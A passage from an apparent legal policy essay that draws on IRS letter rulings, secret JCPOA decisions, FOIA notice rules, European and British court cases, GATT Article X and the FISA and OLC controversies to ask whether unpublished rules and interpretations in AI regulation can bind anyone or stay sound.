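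The lawsuit that followed revealed that the IRS stored most rulings under the taxpayer's name and threw them away after four years. It kept rulings of lasting value in a permanent file, arranged by section of the tax code, with a card index that usually summarised them. Before 1967 the IRS called this the "precedent" file. Staff then restamped more than 2,000 feet of files with the word "reference".

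From July 1967, agencies had to index the interpretations they adopted. A House of Representatives report had suggested that an agency could withhold advice to one person if it didn't rely on that advice as precedent in other cases. The timing suggests that the IRS renamed the file to take advantage of this, though the judge, Aubrey Robinson, did not find that it had.

Robinson concluded that the IRS used its old rulings just as courts use old decisions, except that it never cited them in new ones. The IRS maintained that its rulings were not precedent, because the official writing a new one took only the legal principle from the old one and reached an independent conclusion. The distinction is reasonable, since a lawyer can use an old memorandum to find the relevant cases without accepting its answer. But the IRS also said that if the law hadn't changed and the facts were similar, a new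 ruling was "bound to hold the same" as the old one. Its manual required anyone changing a position to get approval from the level that had approved the original ruling or a higher one. The IRS had also relied on unpublished letter rulings in court at least once.

Tax lawyers shared letter rulings among themselves, and the IRS knew it. Robinson called the result a body of "private law", open to specialists and to clients who could afford them. The IRS found an earlier ruling very persuasive when someone pointed it out, so two companies with the same facts could have had different chances of a good result, depending on whether their lawyers had seen the relevant ruling.

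Robinson ordered the IRS to disclose the records, subject to protection for confidential business information. In 1974 the D.C. Circuit upheld the order for letter rulings but let the IRS withhold the technical advice memoranda, because they dealt directly with information in tax returns, which the law kept confidential. On appeal, the IRS no longer disputed that both kinds of document were interpretations it had adopted, as Tax Notes' *FOIA Requires Disclosure of Letter Rulings* shows.

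Congress took up the issue at a November 1975 hearing, recorded in the Senate Finance Committee's *Public Inspection of IRS Private Letter Rulings* (1975). The following year it enacted section 6110 of the tax code, which requires the IRS to make its written rulings public after removing names and other identifying details. The section also bars anyone from using or citing a ruling as precedent unless Treasury regulations allow it.

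The ban on precedent lets the IRS correct a mistake in one letter instead of having to repeat it for everyone else. But it probably does little to stop staff from consulting old answers, since they did so even back when the IRS never cited its rulings. The ban mainly stops a taxpayer from demanding the same treatment as a competitor. Publishing the letters does more to expose a hidden rule, because outsiders can compare them and see whether the IRS decides similar cases the same way.

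The IRS continued to produce other kinds of unpublished guidance, including "field service advice", the lawyers' memoranda to field staff that the D.C. Circuit ordered it to release in 1997. In a complaint reproduced in Tax Notes, Tax Analysts alleged that the national office kept this advice on file for lawyers to use when writing letter rulings, arguing cases and preparing more advice. It also alleged that one of the advice's main purposes was to keep the IRS's legal positions uniform. These were one side's allegations, but an agency with thousands of cases would find it hard to be uniform without reusing old answers.

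The IRS also withheld its decisions denying or revoking tax exemptions until the D.C. Circuit ruled against it in 2003 (Tax Notes, *IRS Must Disclose Determinations Revoking or Denying Tax Exemptions*). According to an IRS summary of the decision, keeping refusals completely secret would have prevented the public monitoring that Congress wanted. Refusals are useful evidence of precedent because someone who sees only the exemptions an agency grants cannot tell what it considers disqualifying. Tax Analysts was still suing over other unpublished advice more than three decades after it began, according to its brief (Tax Notes, *Tax Analysts Urges Rejection of IRS's Argument Against Disclosure of Two-Hour Advice*).

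### The Iran agreement's confidential exemptions

Outsiders were eventually able to compare confidential rulings on the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement with the public text they interpreted. Under the agreement, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. A Joint Commission of Iran, six world powers and the European Union oversaw the agreement. Under *Annex IV*, the commission made most decisions by consensus and kept its work confidential unless it decided otherwise.

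On 1 September 2016, Albright and Stricker (2016) reported in *JCPOA Exemptions Revealed* that the commission had secretly exempted some of Iran's nuclear material and facilities before the agreement took effect that January. The two, who worked at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, cited officials they didn't name. Reuters covered their account the same day in *U.S., others agreed to 'secret' exemptions for Iran after nuclear deal* (Landay 2016) but could not verify it. A State Department spokesman denied that there were any "exceptions" to the agreement.

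That December, the parties released eight documents through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, as attachments to its *Communication Dated 21 December 2016 to the Agency* (2016). The documents confirmed that the commission had made decisions of the kind Albright and Stricker described, but not all of them changed what the agreement meant.

The decision on hot cells probably did not set a precedent. Hot cells are shielded chambers for handling radioactive material, and large ones can be misused to separate plutonium for a weapon. Under the JCPOA, Iran needed the Joint Commission's approval for any cell larger than six cubic metres. The JCPOA Joint Commission's *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2016) approved 19 cells by size and location, mainly for producing medical and industrial isotopes. The agreement's public text gave the commission this power.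 An approval can still encourage more requests, though, and Albright and Stricker believed that Iran was trying to use this one as a precedent for operating more large cells.

Another JCPOA Joint Commission decision from the same day, *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2016), concerned heavy water, which some nuclear reactors need. The agreement capped Iran's stock at 130 tonnes, but the commission let Iran send the excess abroad before finding a buyer. Albright and Stricker reported that Iran stored large amounts in Oman and kept control of them, which they thought effectively let Iran exceed the cap. They are right if the cap covered all the heavy water Iran owned, but the commission had in effect read it as covering only what Iran kept at home. One reviewer of Albright and Stricker's report asked whether Iran could use the same reasoning to store enriched uranium abroad.

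The commission's treatment of nuclear waste was the most significant change. The agreement limited Iran to 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium gas "or the equivalent in different chemical forms". But according to RFE/RL's *Iran, World Powers Release Restricted Nuclear Documents* (2016), the commission classed uranium in certain waste as "unrecoverable" in the released documents, so it didn't count towards the limit. Albright and Stricker recount in *In Response to Reactions over our JCPOA Exemptions Paper* that the State Department held that the limit applied only to "usable" uranium. If that is correct, the commission only clarified the agreement. But a reader of the public text would probably have assumed that uranium in waste was one of the "different chemical forms".

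Albright and Stricker warned that this decision would make similar requests harder to refuse. Four months later, the JCPOA Joint Commission's *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2017) applied the same category to uranium stuck in the equipment of a closed plant. Albright's *Comment on New Joint Commission Decision to Address Iran's Hold Up Material* gives the reported amount as 100 kilograms. This time the commission required Iran to flush the equipment with depleted uranium under IAEA verification, and allowed it to use the same process for any uranium left there in future. The commission didn't cite the earlier waste decision and may have judged the new request on its merits, but it reused the category and set a rule for later cases.

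Confidential interpretation could also make the agreement stricter. Iran had promised not to build facilities for turning reactor fuel back into uranium gas. The JCPOA Joint Commission's *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2015) specified that the promise ruled out building even one component of a recovery line.

The European Union released the documents with a letter calling them "merely" clarifications, according to VOA. A clarification can reach further than an exemption, although the letter made the decisions sound less important. If officials exempt one batch of waste from a limit, the limit still applies to the next batch, unless they decide that it never covered that kind of waste at all. An AI regulator could likewise free every similar model from review by describing an exclusion as a clarification of "covered model".

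The Wisconsin Project's *The Real Problem with Iran's Nuclear Exemptions Is Secrecy* described the known exemptions as minor. Its greater concern was that the commission could approve others, such as tests of new centrifuges, without the public ever knowing. One important difference from AI regulation is that the commission dealt with a single country that helped make each decision, while an AI regulator deals with several rival companies, most of which won't know what it has told the others.

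### What 28 messages can show

The closest American parallel in AI is the set of 28 withheld messages about trusted partners that officials sent to laboratories over about twelve weeks. The number alone doesn't show that officials were creating precedent. One laboratory may have submitted its customers in batches and received a reply for each batch, or officials may have judged every organisation afresh. Bot Mutiny reports a page count that averages less than two pages per message, so many may contain no reasons.

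The tax files show that the number of rulings is weak evidence for or against their use as precedent. The IRS discarded most of its letters but kept six index cards on the meaning of "mining". One email that reviewers consult every week would matter more as precedent than 27 emails they never reopen.

A subject index of past clearances, made for staff to use in their work, would be better evidence that officials treat clearances as precedent. The list of withheld records that the government prepared for the lawsuit is not such an index. Officials would also show that they were using precedent if they cited an earlier clearance in a new message or formally withdrew an old one. Instructions to reviewers about who must approve a departure from past practice would be equally good evidence.

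Uniform wording is weaker evidence, because officials often copy a template without thinking about its legal effect. It is stronger evidence when the repeated words state a legal claim. The Joint Commission wrote in several of its decisions that they represented "a common understanding of the scope of the relevant commitments", but left that statement out when it approved the hot cells. If AI officials repeatedly wrote that an organisation "qualifies because it operates critical infrastructure", they would probably be applying a standard, whereas repeatedly writing only "approved" would show much less.

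The response to Protect Democracy's request weakly suggests that no index existed. A running list of cleared organisations would identify the trusted partners, so the request should have covered it, but the four agencies listed only messages to laboratories. They may have missed a list, or another agency may have held it. Twelve weeks is also a short time to build a filing system.

If officials approved a power company for one laboratory but refused a very similar company for another without explaining the difference, that would be evidence that confidential rulings don't become precedent. Outsiders can't check for such inconsistencies while the names and refusals are secret. FOIA limits how far an agency may use an unpublished ruling against a private party, but staff can still consult unpublished rulings when deciding whom to approve.

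### Whether fast-changing models keep rulings from lasting

AI may change too quickly for rulings to become precedent. Each new model has different skills and safeguards. A decision that one model's safeguards were too weak may have little bearing on its successor, especially if other public models have since caught up. Even the IRS expected a new ruling to match an old one only if the facts were similar and the law hadn't changed. An AI reviewer could nearly always point to a factual difference, and officials could revise the framework or the threshold.

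This argument is convincing for rulings that depend on what a particular model can do. If officials decide that a model scoring 64 on a hacking test needs a two-week delay, the decision may be useless once every leading model scores 80.

Rapid change can make staff rely more on old answers. In *Coastal States*, the D.C. Circuit noted that energy officials worked in an atmosphere of crisis while policy kept changing. Companies that asked for a formal interpretation could wait months or years. Officials lost one firm's request and then took eight months to act on the second copy. The court thought these conditions made informal memoranda more important, because auditors and companies still needed to know what the rules meant. AI reviewers with 30 days to examine a model may have the same reason to look for an answer a colleague has already written.

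Some questions also come up with every model, and their answers don't depend much on how well the model writes code. Officials will have to decide each time whether an improved version counts as new, whether a limited preview counts as "release", and whether a foreign-owned company may have early access.

Trusted partners may change least of all. A bank or power company that officials cleared for one model will probably want the next one too, and its ownership and security staff may be much the same six months later. A reviewer could decide most easily by looking up what officials said last time.

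## Whether an unpublished rule can legally bind anyone

A reviewer may be breaking federal law if she rejects a laboratory because of what a colleague privately told another one. She can usually avoid this by sending the laboratory she is rejecting a copy of the earlier answer in time. Under American law, whether an unpublished rule binds someone depends heavily on whether that person knew about it, though European courts have often required more than knowledge.

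Suppose officials use an existing licensing power to forbid anyone from letting a foreign national use a covered frontier model during its first 90 days on the market. They don't publish the rule, but they send the full text to a laboratory that is about to release such a model. They don't tell the laboratory's customers. The laboratory ignores the rule. One customer, a small software company that has never heard of the rule, also breaks it by letting a Canadian engineer use the model. Officials fine both the laboratory and the company.

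### Actual notice in the United States

FOIA (section 552 of title 5 of the US Code) requires agencies to publish substantive rules and interpretations "of general applicability" in the Federal Register, even if nobody requests them. If an agency leaves one out, the same section, *Public information; agency rules, opinions, orders, records, and proceedings* (2012), provides that nobody may "in any manner be required to resort to, or be adversely affected by" it unless they had "actual and timely notice of the terms".

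The 90-day rule applies to everyone, so officials should have published it. They can still fine the laboratory, which read the rule before it acted, but not the software company. According to FindLaw's *Freedom of Information Act Guide* (1998), courts can invalidate what an agency does under an unpublished rule, but they won't help a complainant who had notice.

Officials can bind the laboratory by sending it one email, even if its competitors and the voters don't know the rule exists. This is close to Fuller's minimum requirement, which is to tell the affected party.

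A company's lawyers could still argue about what counts as notice. The staff who saw the AI framework at the White House in August could not photograph it, and remembering a seven-page document may not count as notice of its terms. The statute lifts the protection only "to the extent" that a person had notice, so officials could probably hold a company only to the parts its staff had learned. Anthropic might have argued in June that ninety minutes was not "timely" notice. But Lutnick's letter named one company and two models, so it probably wasn't a rule of general applicability that officials had to print in the Federal Register.

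Under a separate paragraph of section 552, an agency may use an earlier order, interpretation or staff instruction as precedent against a private party only if it has indexed the document and made it public, or if that party had actual and timely notice of it. Suppose officials refuse to let a foreign-owned bank become a trusted partner of one laboratory, and want to cite that refusal when a second laboratory proposes a similar bank. They must first index and publish the refusal or tell the second laboratory its terms. The restriction applies only when an agency uses a precedent against somebody, so it would not stop officials from relying on a secret ruling to let a model skip its review.

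Classification leaves a bigger gap in the protection against unpublished rules. FOIA's exemptions, including the one for properly classified matters, begin with "This section does not apply". Read literally, those words remove both the duty to publish a classified rule and the protection for people who never heard of it. The Federal Register (2026) printed Trump's order on 5 June, but not the classified threshold. If officials had properly classified the 90-day rule, the software company couldn't use section 552 to challenge its fine.

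A company fined under an unpublished rule could challenge the fine under the Constitution, because due process requires fair warning before punishment. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the D.C. Circuit cancelled a $25,000 fine because the Environmental Protection Agency had not given the company fair warning of how it interpreted a rule on disposing of toxic chemicals. The rule itself was public, so a company fined under a wholly secret rule should have a stronger case.

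Neither protection helps much if the laboratory obeys the rule. The laboratory would cut off the Canadian engineer, and officials would have no reason to fine the software company. The company could argue that the rule had "adversely affected" it, but officials would reply that they had applied the rule only to a laboratory that knew about it. Fable 5's users were in a similar position during what the Brennan Center (2026) called a "chaotic" ban.

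Officials may also be able to skip asking for comments beforehand. Agencies normally publish a proposed rule first, but the U.S. Code's *Rule making* excuses them if they name and notify everyone the rule would bind. Congress wanted to keep the Federal Register free of notices meant for particular parties, such as a railway whose rates officials were setting. Officials could use this exception for a rule that bound only a few developers. For the 90-day rule, which also binds customers, they would need another exception, perhaps the one for military and foreign affairs.

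None of this applies to secret opinions of the FISA court, because the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* (2024) excludes courts from its definition of an agency.

### An unpublished list at Vienna airport

On 25 September 2005, security staff at Vienna airport stopped Gottfried Heinrich for carrying tennis racquets in his cabin baggage. He boarded anyway, and they ordered him off the aircraft. *A list of articles prohibited on board aeroplanes cannot be enforced* (2009), the European Court of Justice's press release on the case that followed, explains the supposed basis for the ban. A published 2002 regulation prohibited items including "baseball clubs or similar instruments". The European Commission adopted more detailed measures in 2003 and put them in an annex, which it amended in 2004 and never published. The Commission stressed in the amendment's preamble that passengers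 needed clear information about what they could not carry.

In *Gottfried Heinrich* (2009), an Austrian tribunal asked the European Court of Justice whether an unpublished annex could bind anyone. The Court held that the annex had no binding force so far as it tried to impose obligations on individuals, because people must be able to find out exactly what their duties are and act accordingly. This applied whether the annex addressed passengers directly or told governments to stop them. The Court added that it couldn't even find that the annex had changed the list of banned articles, because the annex was unpublished.

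Under this ruling, an EU regulator could not fine the software company, whatever the AI Act allowed it to keep confidential. The laboratory would have a good defence too, because the Court required proper publication in the EU's Official Journal, not just knowledge of the rule. The annex didn't bind Heinrich even though he knew before he boarded that the staff objected to his racquets.

*Heinrich* does leave room for secrecy. The 2002 regulation allowed officials to withhold three kinds of measure and share them only with people who needed to know:

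- performance criteria and acceptance tests for equipment
- detailed procedures containing sensitive information
- detailed criteria for exemption from security measures

The Court objected that a list of banned articles didn't belong to any of these categories. European lawmakers could probably write a similar clause to keep the questions in an AI test secret. They might also try to hide the criteria for exempting a model, as the aviation regulation did for its own exemptions. The ruling would be of little use against such criteria, since it protects people from secret obligations and an exemption removes an obligation.

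### Cigarette standards that only some people had read

The same court has since accepted that an unpublished text can bind those who have access to it. An EU directive limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide in cigarette smoke, and requires laboratories to measure them using methods set by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The EU did not publish those methods in its Official Journal. In 2018 a Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking asked the national product safety authority to check that filter cigarettes complied. The foundation wanted a different method because smokers cover part of the filter when they hold a cigarette, which changes what they inhale.

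In *Filter cigarettes* (2022), the European Court of Justice held that a published directive may refer to unpublished standards if the reference is clear. The standards bound manufacturers, who could get the official text from national standards bodies, but not the general public. A Rotterdam court then ruled that the authority could not use the ISO method against the foundation. Baldari (2026) recounts in *EU Court rules cigarette emissions tests must be freely accessible to all* that the Rotterdam court also found the method inadequate because it did not account for the covered filter.

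The case returned to Luxembourg on appeal. In *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), the European Court of Justice found that everyone in the dispute did have access to the official standards, so the foundation could not insist on another method. But the Court also required access to such standards to be "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory", with the EU paying where necessary.

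Officials who wanted to fine the laboratory under the 90-day rule would rely on the 2022 ruling, because the laboratory had the official text. The laboratory would answer that any manufacturer could obtain the cigarette standards, whereas officials chose who could read the AI rule. Sending a letter to one company does not provide general or non-discriminatory access. The laboratory seems to have the better argument, though neither cigarette ruling concerned a rule that officials had deliberately concealed.

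The foundation wanted to stop the authority from using an unpublished standard to reject its complaint, not to escape a duty of its own. An outsider could want the same in AI regulation. Suppose a published law banned models that pose "a serious cyber risk", and an unpublished standard defined that as a score of 60 or more. A hospital attacked with a model that scored 58 could ask a court to apply the published words without the number. After the 2026 ruling, the hospital might lose that argument if its lawyers had already seen the standard.

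### Two detention policies in Britain

From April 2006 to September 2008, the British Home Office had two policies on foreign prisoners who had finished their sentences and faced deportation. The published policy presumed that officials would release them, but under a secret one officials detained nearly all of them. The Home Office had adopted the secret policy amid a scandal over the release of more than 1,000 foreign prisoners whom nobody had considered for deportation. Home Secretary Charles Clarke lost his job over the scandal. The New Law Journal reports that Lord Dyson, in the Supreme Court's lead judgment on the policy, found "clear evidence" that officials had told caseworkers to conceal the true reason for detention.

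Walumba Lumba and Kadian Mighty brought the case described in the UK Supreme Court's official summary, *Walumba Lumba (Congo) 1 and 2 v Secretary of State* (2011). They won by six votes to three. The majority held that the Home Office had falsely imprisoned them by following an unpublished policy that contradicted the published one. But the Court awarded only nominal damages because officials could lawfully have detained both men under the published policy, according to UK Constitutional Law's *Lumba v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011).

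Law Gazette's *Damages* sets out the duties the justices recognised. Officials must publish what a person needs to know to make "informed and meaningful representations" before a decision, but they need not publish every policy. They must also follow their published policy unless they have good reasons not to, and they can't use an unpublished policy to justify departing from it.

If Britain adopted the 90-day rule as an internal policy for using a power that Parliament had granted, the laboratory could argue its case before officials decided, because it had the text. It would then have little reason to complain about secrecy alone. The software company had no such chance, so its fine would probably be unlawful. The laboratory would have a stronger case if the government had also published a policy saying that anyone may use a model once it is on sale. Officials could not rely on the secret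 rule to override that policy, and telling the laboratory about the contradiction in advance would not necessarily fix the problem.

OLC has taken almost the opposite view, that a President may depart from a published executive order without telling anyone. A British court would also have been interested in the legal basis of the June letter to Anthropic. As the Harvard Law Review notes, BIS had said that "potential access" does not count as a release of controlled technology, yet the letter required a licence before foreign nationals could use a model whose outputs did not yet exist.

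### Law that people can find

The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU's court, hears complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention allows a government to interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law". A statute meets this test only if people can find it and its wording is precise enough for them to foresee how officials will apply it.

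The European Court of Human Rights' *Liberty and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2008) concerned the interception of phone calls and other messages into and out of Britain. The statute gave ministers wide discretion and required them to make "such arrangements as he considers necessary" to protect the material. Ministers kept these arrangements secret. The judgment recounts that a British tribunal saw no problem with this because people knew the safeguards existed and officials did not have to publish "precise details". The government argued that disclosure would reveal its methods, according to The Irish Times' *Liberty and Other organisations -v- the United Kingdom*.

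The Strasbourg judges ruled against Britain because its law had not set out "in a form accessible to the public any indication of the procedure" for selecting, sharing, storing and destroying what officials intercepted (quoted in Data Protection Thinker, 2008). The judges noted that Britain had since published a code of practice on the subject, which suggested that it could safely have disclosed more. "Any indication" is a modest standard, and a decent public summary might meet it.

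In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the court again required surveillance law to be accessible, but accepted that people need not be able to foresee when officials will watch them, because they could then evade surveillance. Publishing the rules was not enough, and the court found a violation partly because no independent body had authorised the warrants.

That allowance for surveillance wouldn't help a government defend the 90-day rule, because officials want people to obey the rule, and people can only do that if they know about it. The Convention similarly requires any interference with property to be lawful. A fine is such an interference, so the software company would very likely win. The laboratory would find it harder to win. In *Groppera Radio v. Switzerland* (1990), the court accepted technical broadcasting rules that Switzerland had not published in full,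 because a specialist company could be expected to seek them out. But those rules were available to anyone who asked, unlike the laboratory's letter.

*Liberty* would apply more directly if reviewers could read customers' conversations with a model. A customer could then demand a public account of which conversations officials may select and when they must destroy them. Disclosing the procedure to the laboratory in confidence would not satisfy that demand, because the customer's privacy is at stake.

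### Publication between trading states

Governments also have publication duties to each other. Article X of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) requires them to publish trade laws and "administrative rulings of general application" promptly, so that "governments and traders" can learn of them. The article covers restrictions on exports as well as imports. *From the Periphery to the Center* (Ala'i, 2008) traces it to a 1947 State Department proposal influenced by the then-new American statute on agency procedure, from which section 552 descends.

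Article X usually doesn't cover a letter to one company. In a 1997 dispute over American limits on underwear from Costa Rica, a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel said that a restriction on one company or shipment is not "of general application", but one that affects an unidentified number of traders is. ASEAN's *Administrative rulings* adds that a decision in a single case counts if it sets or revises criteria for future cases. By this test, the United States would not have to publish an email clearing one bank as a trusted partner. But an email saying that no partner may have a foreign parent company would count as a general ruling, even if officials sent it to only one laboratory.

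The 90-day rule is also general, and telling the laboratory about it would not satisfy Article X, because other traders and foreign governments would still not know. Occidental College's *Publication and Administration of Trade Regulations* summarises Article X as also requiring "uniform, impartial and reasonable" administration. That requirement could matter if officials secretly excused one laboratory and not another.

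The United States would have several answers. The GATT covers goods, and access to a model on a company's own computers looks more like a service, though the WTO's agreement on services has its own publication duty. Article X does not require governments to disclose confidential information if that would impede law enforcement, harm the public interest or prejudice the "legitimate commercial interests of particular enterprises", according to the WTO's *Article X Publication and Administration of Trade Regulations*. That exception applies more naturally to a model's test results than to the rule itself. A separate security article goes further and lets a government withhold any information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests.

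Only governments can bring WTO complaints. Canada could object that the United States had hidden a rule affecting Canadian engineers, but the laboratory and the software company could not. A ruling in Canada's favour would not cancel either fine.

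## Whether interpretations made in secret are less sound

Even when officials can lawfully enforce a rule that only one company has seen, they may have misread the statute that gives them their power. Secrecy could make such mistakes more likely, because few people read the interpretation and those it affects cannot dispute it. But secrecy might make little difference if the officials are careful lawyers who know facts that outsiders don't. The best evidence comes from secret interpretations that outsiders later read.

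### Every phone record as "relevant"

Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI ask the FISA court for an order to produce "any tangible things", including business records. The government had to show reasonable grounds to believe that the things sought were "relevant to an authorized investigation (other than a threat assessment)". A threat assessment is a preliminary look for possible dangers, and FBI agents can begin one without specific facts about a suspect.

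On 24 May 2006 the court approved orders requiring telephone companies to give the NSA daily records of all their customers' calls. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The government later conceded that a vast amount of this information wasn't directly relevant to terrorism. It argued that the whole collection was relevant because analysts might one day find something useful in it.

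The court had to renew its approval every 90 days, and by early 2015 it had done so 41 times. Many judges took part, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Orders Issued by This Court Interpreting Section 215*. But for seven years none of them wrote an opinion explaining why the statute allowed the programme. The PCLOB, a privacy oversight board within the executive branch, found that the government's 2006 application relied heavily on the court's 2004 opinion about internet records, which concerned a different provision. The national security blog emptywheel notes a supplemental opinion from December 2008 but concludes there was probably no initial one.

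Judge Claire Eagan wrote the first full explanation on 29 August 2013, twelve weeks after *The Guardian* published an order that Edward Snowden had leaked. The court released her opinion in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FISA court defends NSA surveillance decisions* (2013). The American Civil Liberties Union argued that this history undermined the claim, often made in the programme's defence, that the court's involvement guaranteed rigorous oversight. The 41 renewals do look less like 41 checks on the government's reasoning, since the judges usually heard only the government's side and could rely on their colleagues' earlier approvals.

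The ACLU had sued about a week after the leak. In May 2015 the Second Circuit ruled that section 215 did not authorise the programme. In *American Civil Liberties Union v. Clapper*, Judge Lynch (2015) accepted that relevance is a generous standard, which Congress had borrowed from grand jury subpoenas, but pointed out that a subpoena has limits. The government cited one that demanded more than two years of Western Union money order applications for amounts over $1,000, from the company's main agent in Kansas City. Even that broad subpoena covered only one agent and a fixed period, whereas the phone orders covered everybody and had no foreseeable end.

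Lynch also found that the government's interpretation left other words in the statute without effect. The statute required records to be relevant to an investigation, but the government named no particular one. In practice, it listed many terrorist organisations and treated all phone records as relevant to all of them. Congress had also barred the use of section 215 for threat assessments, even though agents need at least some reason to start one. The NSA collected phone records before anyone had a reason to look at them. Lynch saw no limit to the government's argument, which would also allow bulk collection of medical and financial records.

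The government's fallback argument was that Congress had accepted the interpretation by renewing section 215 in 2010 and 2011. Courts often accept this argument for public interpretations, since critics have had a chance to complain to their representatives. Lynch rejected it here because the interpretation was secret. Members of Congress could read a briefing paper only in a secure location and without their staff, and in 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not share the paper with members outside it.

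Other qualified readers thought the government was right. Judge William Pauley upheld the programme in December 2013, reasoning that relevance "has a broad legal meaning". Two of the PCLOB's five members dissented from its conclusion that the programme was illegal, according to PogoWasRight's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board report says NSA bulk metadata collection*. After Congress voted in June 2015 to end the programme, the FISA court let the NSA restart it for a 180-day transition, as the ACLU recounts. Lynch later wrote that Congress had "endorsed our understanding" of relevance. emptywheel's *The Second Circuit Attempts to Reassert Its Non-Definition of Relevant* (2015) examines that claim.

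Pauley's ruling makes it harder to blame secrecy for the interpretation itself. He heard both sides in open court and still agreed with the judges who had ruled in secret, so a judge could at least defend their position in public. Secrecy's effect on how long the interpretation lasted is much clearer. It stood for seven years while no outsider could challenge it, and for 23 months once outsiders could.

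Secrecy is also different from one-sidedness, since a court can hear both sides behind closed doors. Judge Sack's concurring opinion in *ACLU, et al. v. Clapper, et al* (2015) illustrates this with the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government tried to stop *The New York Times* from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Judge Murray Gurfein showed little sympathy for the newspaper in the public part of the hearing. He began to change his mind in the closed part, when the newspaper's lawyers pressed a government witness to say exactly which passages would do harm.

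Sack thought the FISA court might benefit from an opponent too, though he acknowledged that Judge John Bates, who had presided over that court, disagreed. Bates had told the Senate that a privacy advocate was unnecessary in the "vast majority" of cases, which apply a factual standard to a particular target. Bates may well be right about those cases, but the 2006 application was a different kind of case.

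### The interrogation opinion of August 2002

Federal law makes torture a crime and defines it as an act intended to cause "severe" physical or mental pain or suffering. On 1 August 2002, OLC sent the White House an opinion interpreting this definition. John Yoo had drafted most of it, and Jay Bybee, who headed the office, signed it. According to press reporting reproduced by the blog chicobrisbane (2009), Yoo wrote that only pain equal to organ failure or death qualified as torture. Goitein adds that OLC concluded in its interrogation opinions that the laws against torture did not bar methods the President had ordered, although the laws' plain terms seemed to bar them.

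The opinion stood for 22 months, until it leaked in June 2004 and Jack Goldsmith, who had since taken over OLC, withdrew it. He considered it legally flawed because it took an expansive view of presidential power and ignored the need for support from Congress and the courts, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyer Who Withdrew ‘Torture Memos’ Speaks Out*. On 30 December 2004 Daniel Levin, the acting head of OLC, signed a replacement, which the office described as its "authoritative opinion" on the torture statute.

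The leak changed the official reasoning more than it changed what the CIA could do. Bybee had signed a second, classified opinion on the same day in 2002, addressed to John Rizzo at the CIA. According to emptywheel's *Dan Levin’s September Memo* (2009), it discussed ten techniques, including sleep deprivation and waterboarding. Goldsmith temporarily stopped the waterboarding but left this second opinion in force. Levin then approved waterboarding in a letter to the CIA in August 2004, four months before he signed a public opinion that began by calling torture "abhorrent".

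Outsiders had read the definition and could criticize it, but they had not seen how OLC applied it. Publishing a general interpretation therefore may not make the secret decisions under it sounder, because lawyers can adopt a more careful definition and still approve most of the same conduct in a secret letter.

### Corrections from inside

Goldsmith is also the best evidence that government lawyers can correct secret mistakes without public pressure. After taking over OLC, he reviewed its highly classified opinions on presidential power since September 2001, according to PBS. He told William Haynes, the Pentagon's top lawyer, to stop relying on Yoo's separate March 2003 interrogation memorandum in December 2003, six months before the leak and more than four years before the public could read the memorandum.

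Goldsmith was slower to act on the August 2002 opinion. In an account quoted in Human Rights First's *Withdrawing the Torture Memos*, he said that he at first lacked the time to write a replacement and was busy with legal problems in a surveillance programme. His priorities changed when the Abu Ghraib prisoner abuse scandal broke in April 2004, and the leak in June put him under "a lot of pressure". Publicity seems to have sped up the correction, although Goldsmith had found the fault himself.

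Goldsmith resigned that summer, partly because he hoped that doing so would make his withdrawal of the opinions last. An official who trusted the internal process would not have needed to do that. His corrections also depended on a change of personnel, since the lawyers who had written the opinions would probably not have reviewed them so critically.

The FISA court provides a second example of correction in secret. Section 702 of the surveillance statute lets the NSA collect the communications of foreigners abroad under procedures that the court reviews. On 2 May 2011 the government told the court that one form of collection, which tapped the internet's main cables, picked up bundles of messages. A bundle could contain a message to or from a target along with purely domestic emails unrelated to the target, and the NSA could not separate the two during collection.

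Judge Bates questioned the government for months. On 3 October 2011, Bates (2011) ruled in *Memorandum Opinion and Order* that the NSA's procedures for handling these bundles violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Wittes and Bateman (2013), in *The NSA Documents, Part II*, explain that he accepted that the NSA couldn't avoid collecting the bundles, but found that analysts had no duty to remove the irrelevant messages unless they noticed that one was purely domestic. The agency would therefore keep thousands of Americans' messages for at least five years. Bates gave the government 30 days to fix the problem or stop this form of collection, and it changed its procedures by the end of the month.

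Bates did this without pressure from outside the government. The public saw his 81-page opinion only in August 2013, in redacted form, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation requested it under FOIA. Wittes and Bateman took the opinion as a sign that the court's oversight was more robust than critics believed.

But Bates learned of the problem only because the government reported it, and he had no independent way to find out whether officials had misrepresented anything else. The court had approved earlier versions of the programme without understanding what the NSA was collecting. Bates complained that this was the third "substantial misrepresentation" about a major programme that officials had disclosed in less than three years.

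Publication might not have exposed this problem sooner, because outside lawyers could hardly have known how the NSA's equipment bundled emails. By contrast, any lawyer could have asked how every phone call in America could be relevant to an investigation. Secrecy probably does more damage when an interpretation depends on ordinary legal words than when it depends on facts that only the agency knows.

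### The opinions nobody has seen

These cases are a biased sample. Secret opinions often become known because somebody found them shocking enough to leak or important enough to sue over. A routine and correct opinion about how the Treasury may share a database is likely to stay secret.

Suppose the government has written 100 secret opinions and ten of them are badly wrong. Half of the bad ones become public, but only two of the 90 good ones do. The public would know of seven secret opinions, five of them bad, and might conclude that about 70 per cent of secret opinions are bad when the true figure is 10 per cent.

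The selection of opinions that are released can also favour the government. Officials have more reason to release an opinion in which a judge was strict with them than a lenient one. And some bad opinions never become public because nobody noticed what they authorised.

Courts overturn plenty of published interpretations too, so even an unbiased count of secret mistakes would need a comparison. A better test would be to pair a random sample of old secret opinions with published ones on similar questions, and have lawyers grade both without knowing which were secret. Until somebody does this, the famous cases can show how a secret interpretation goes wrong and how long it can last, but not how often secret interpretations go wrong.

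### Whether using a hosted model is an export

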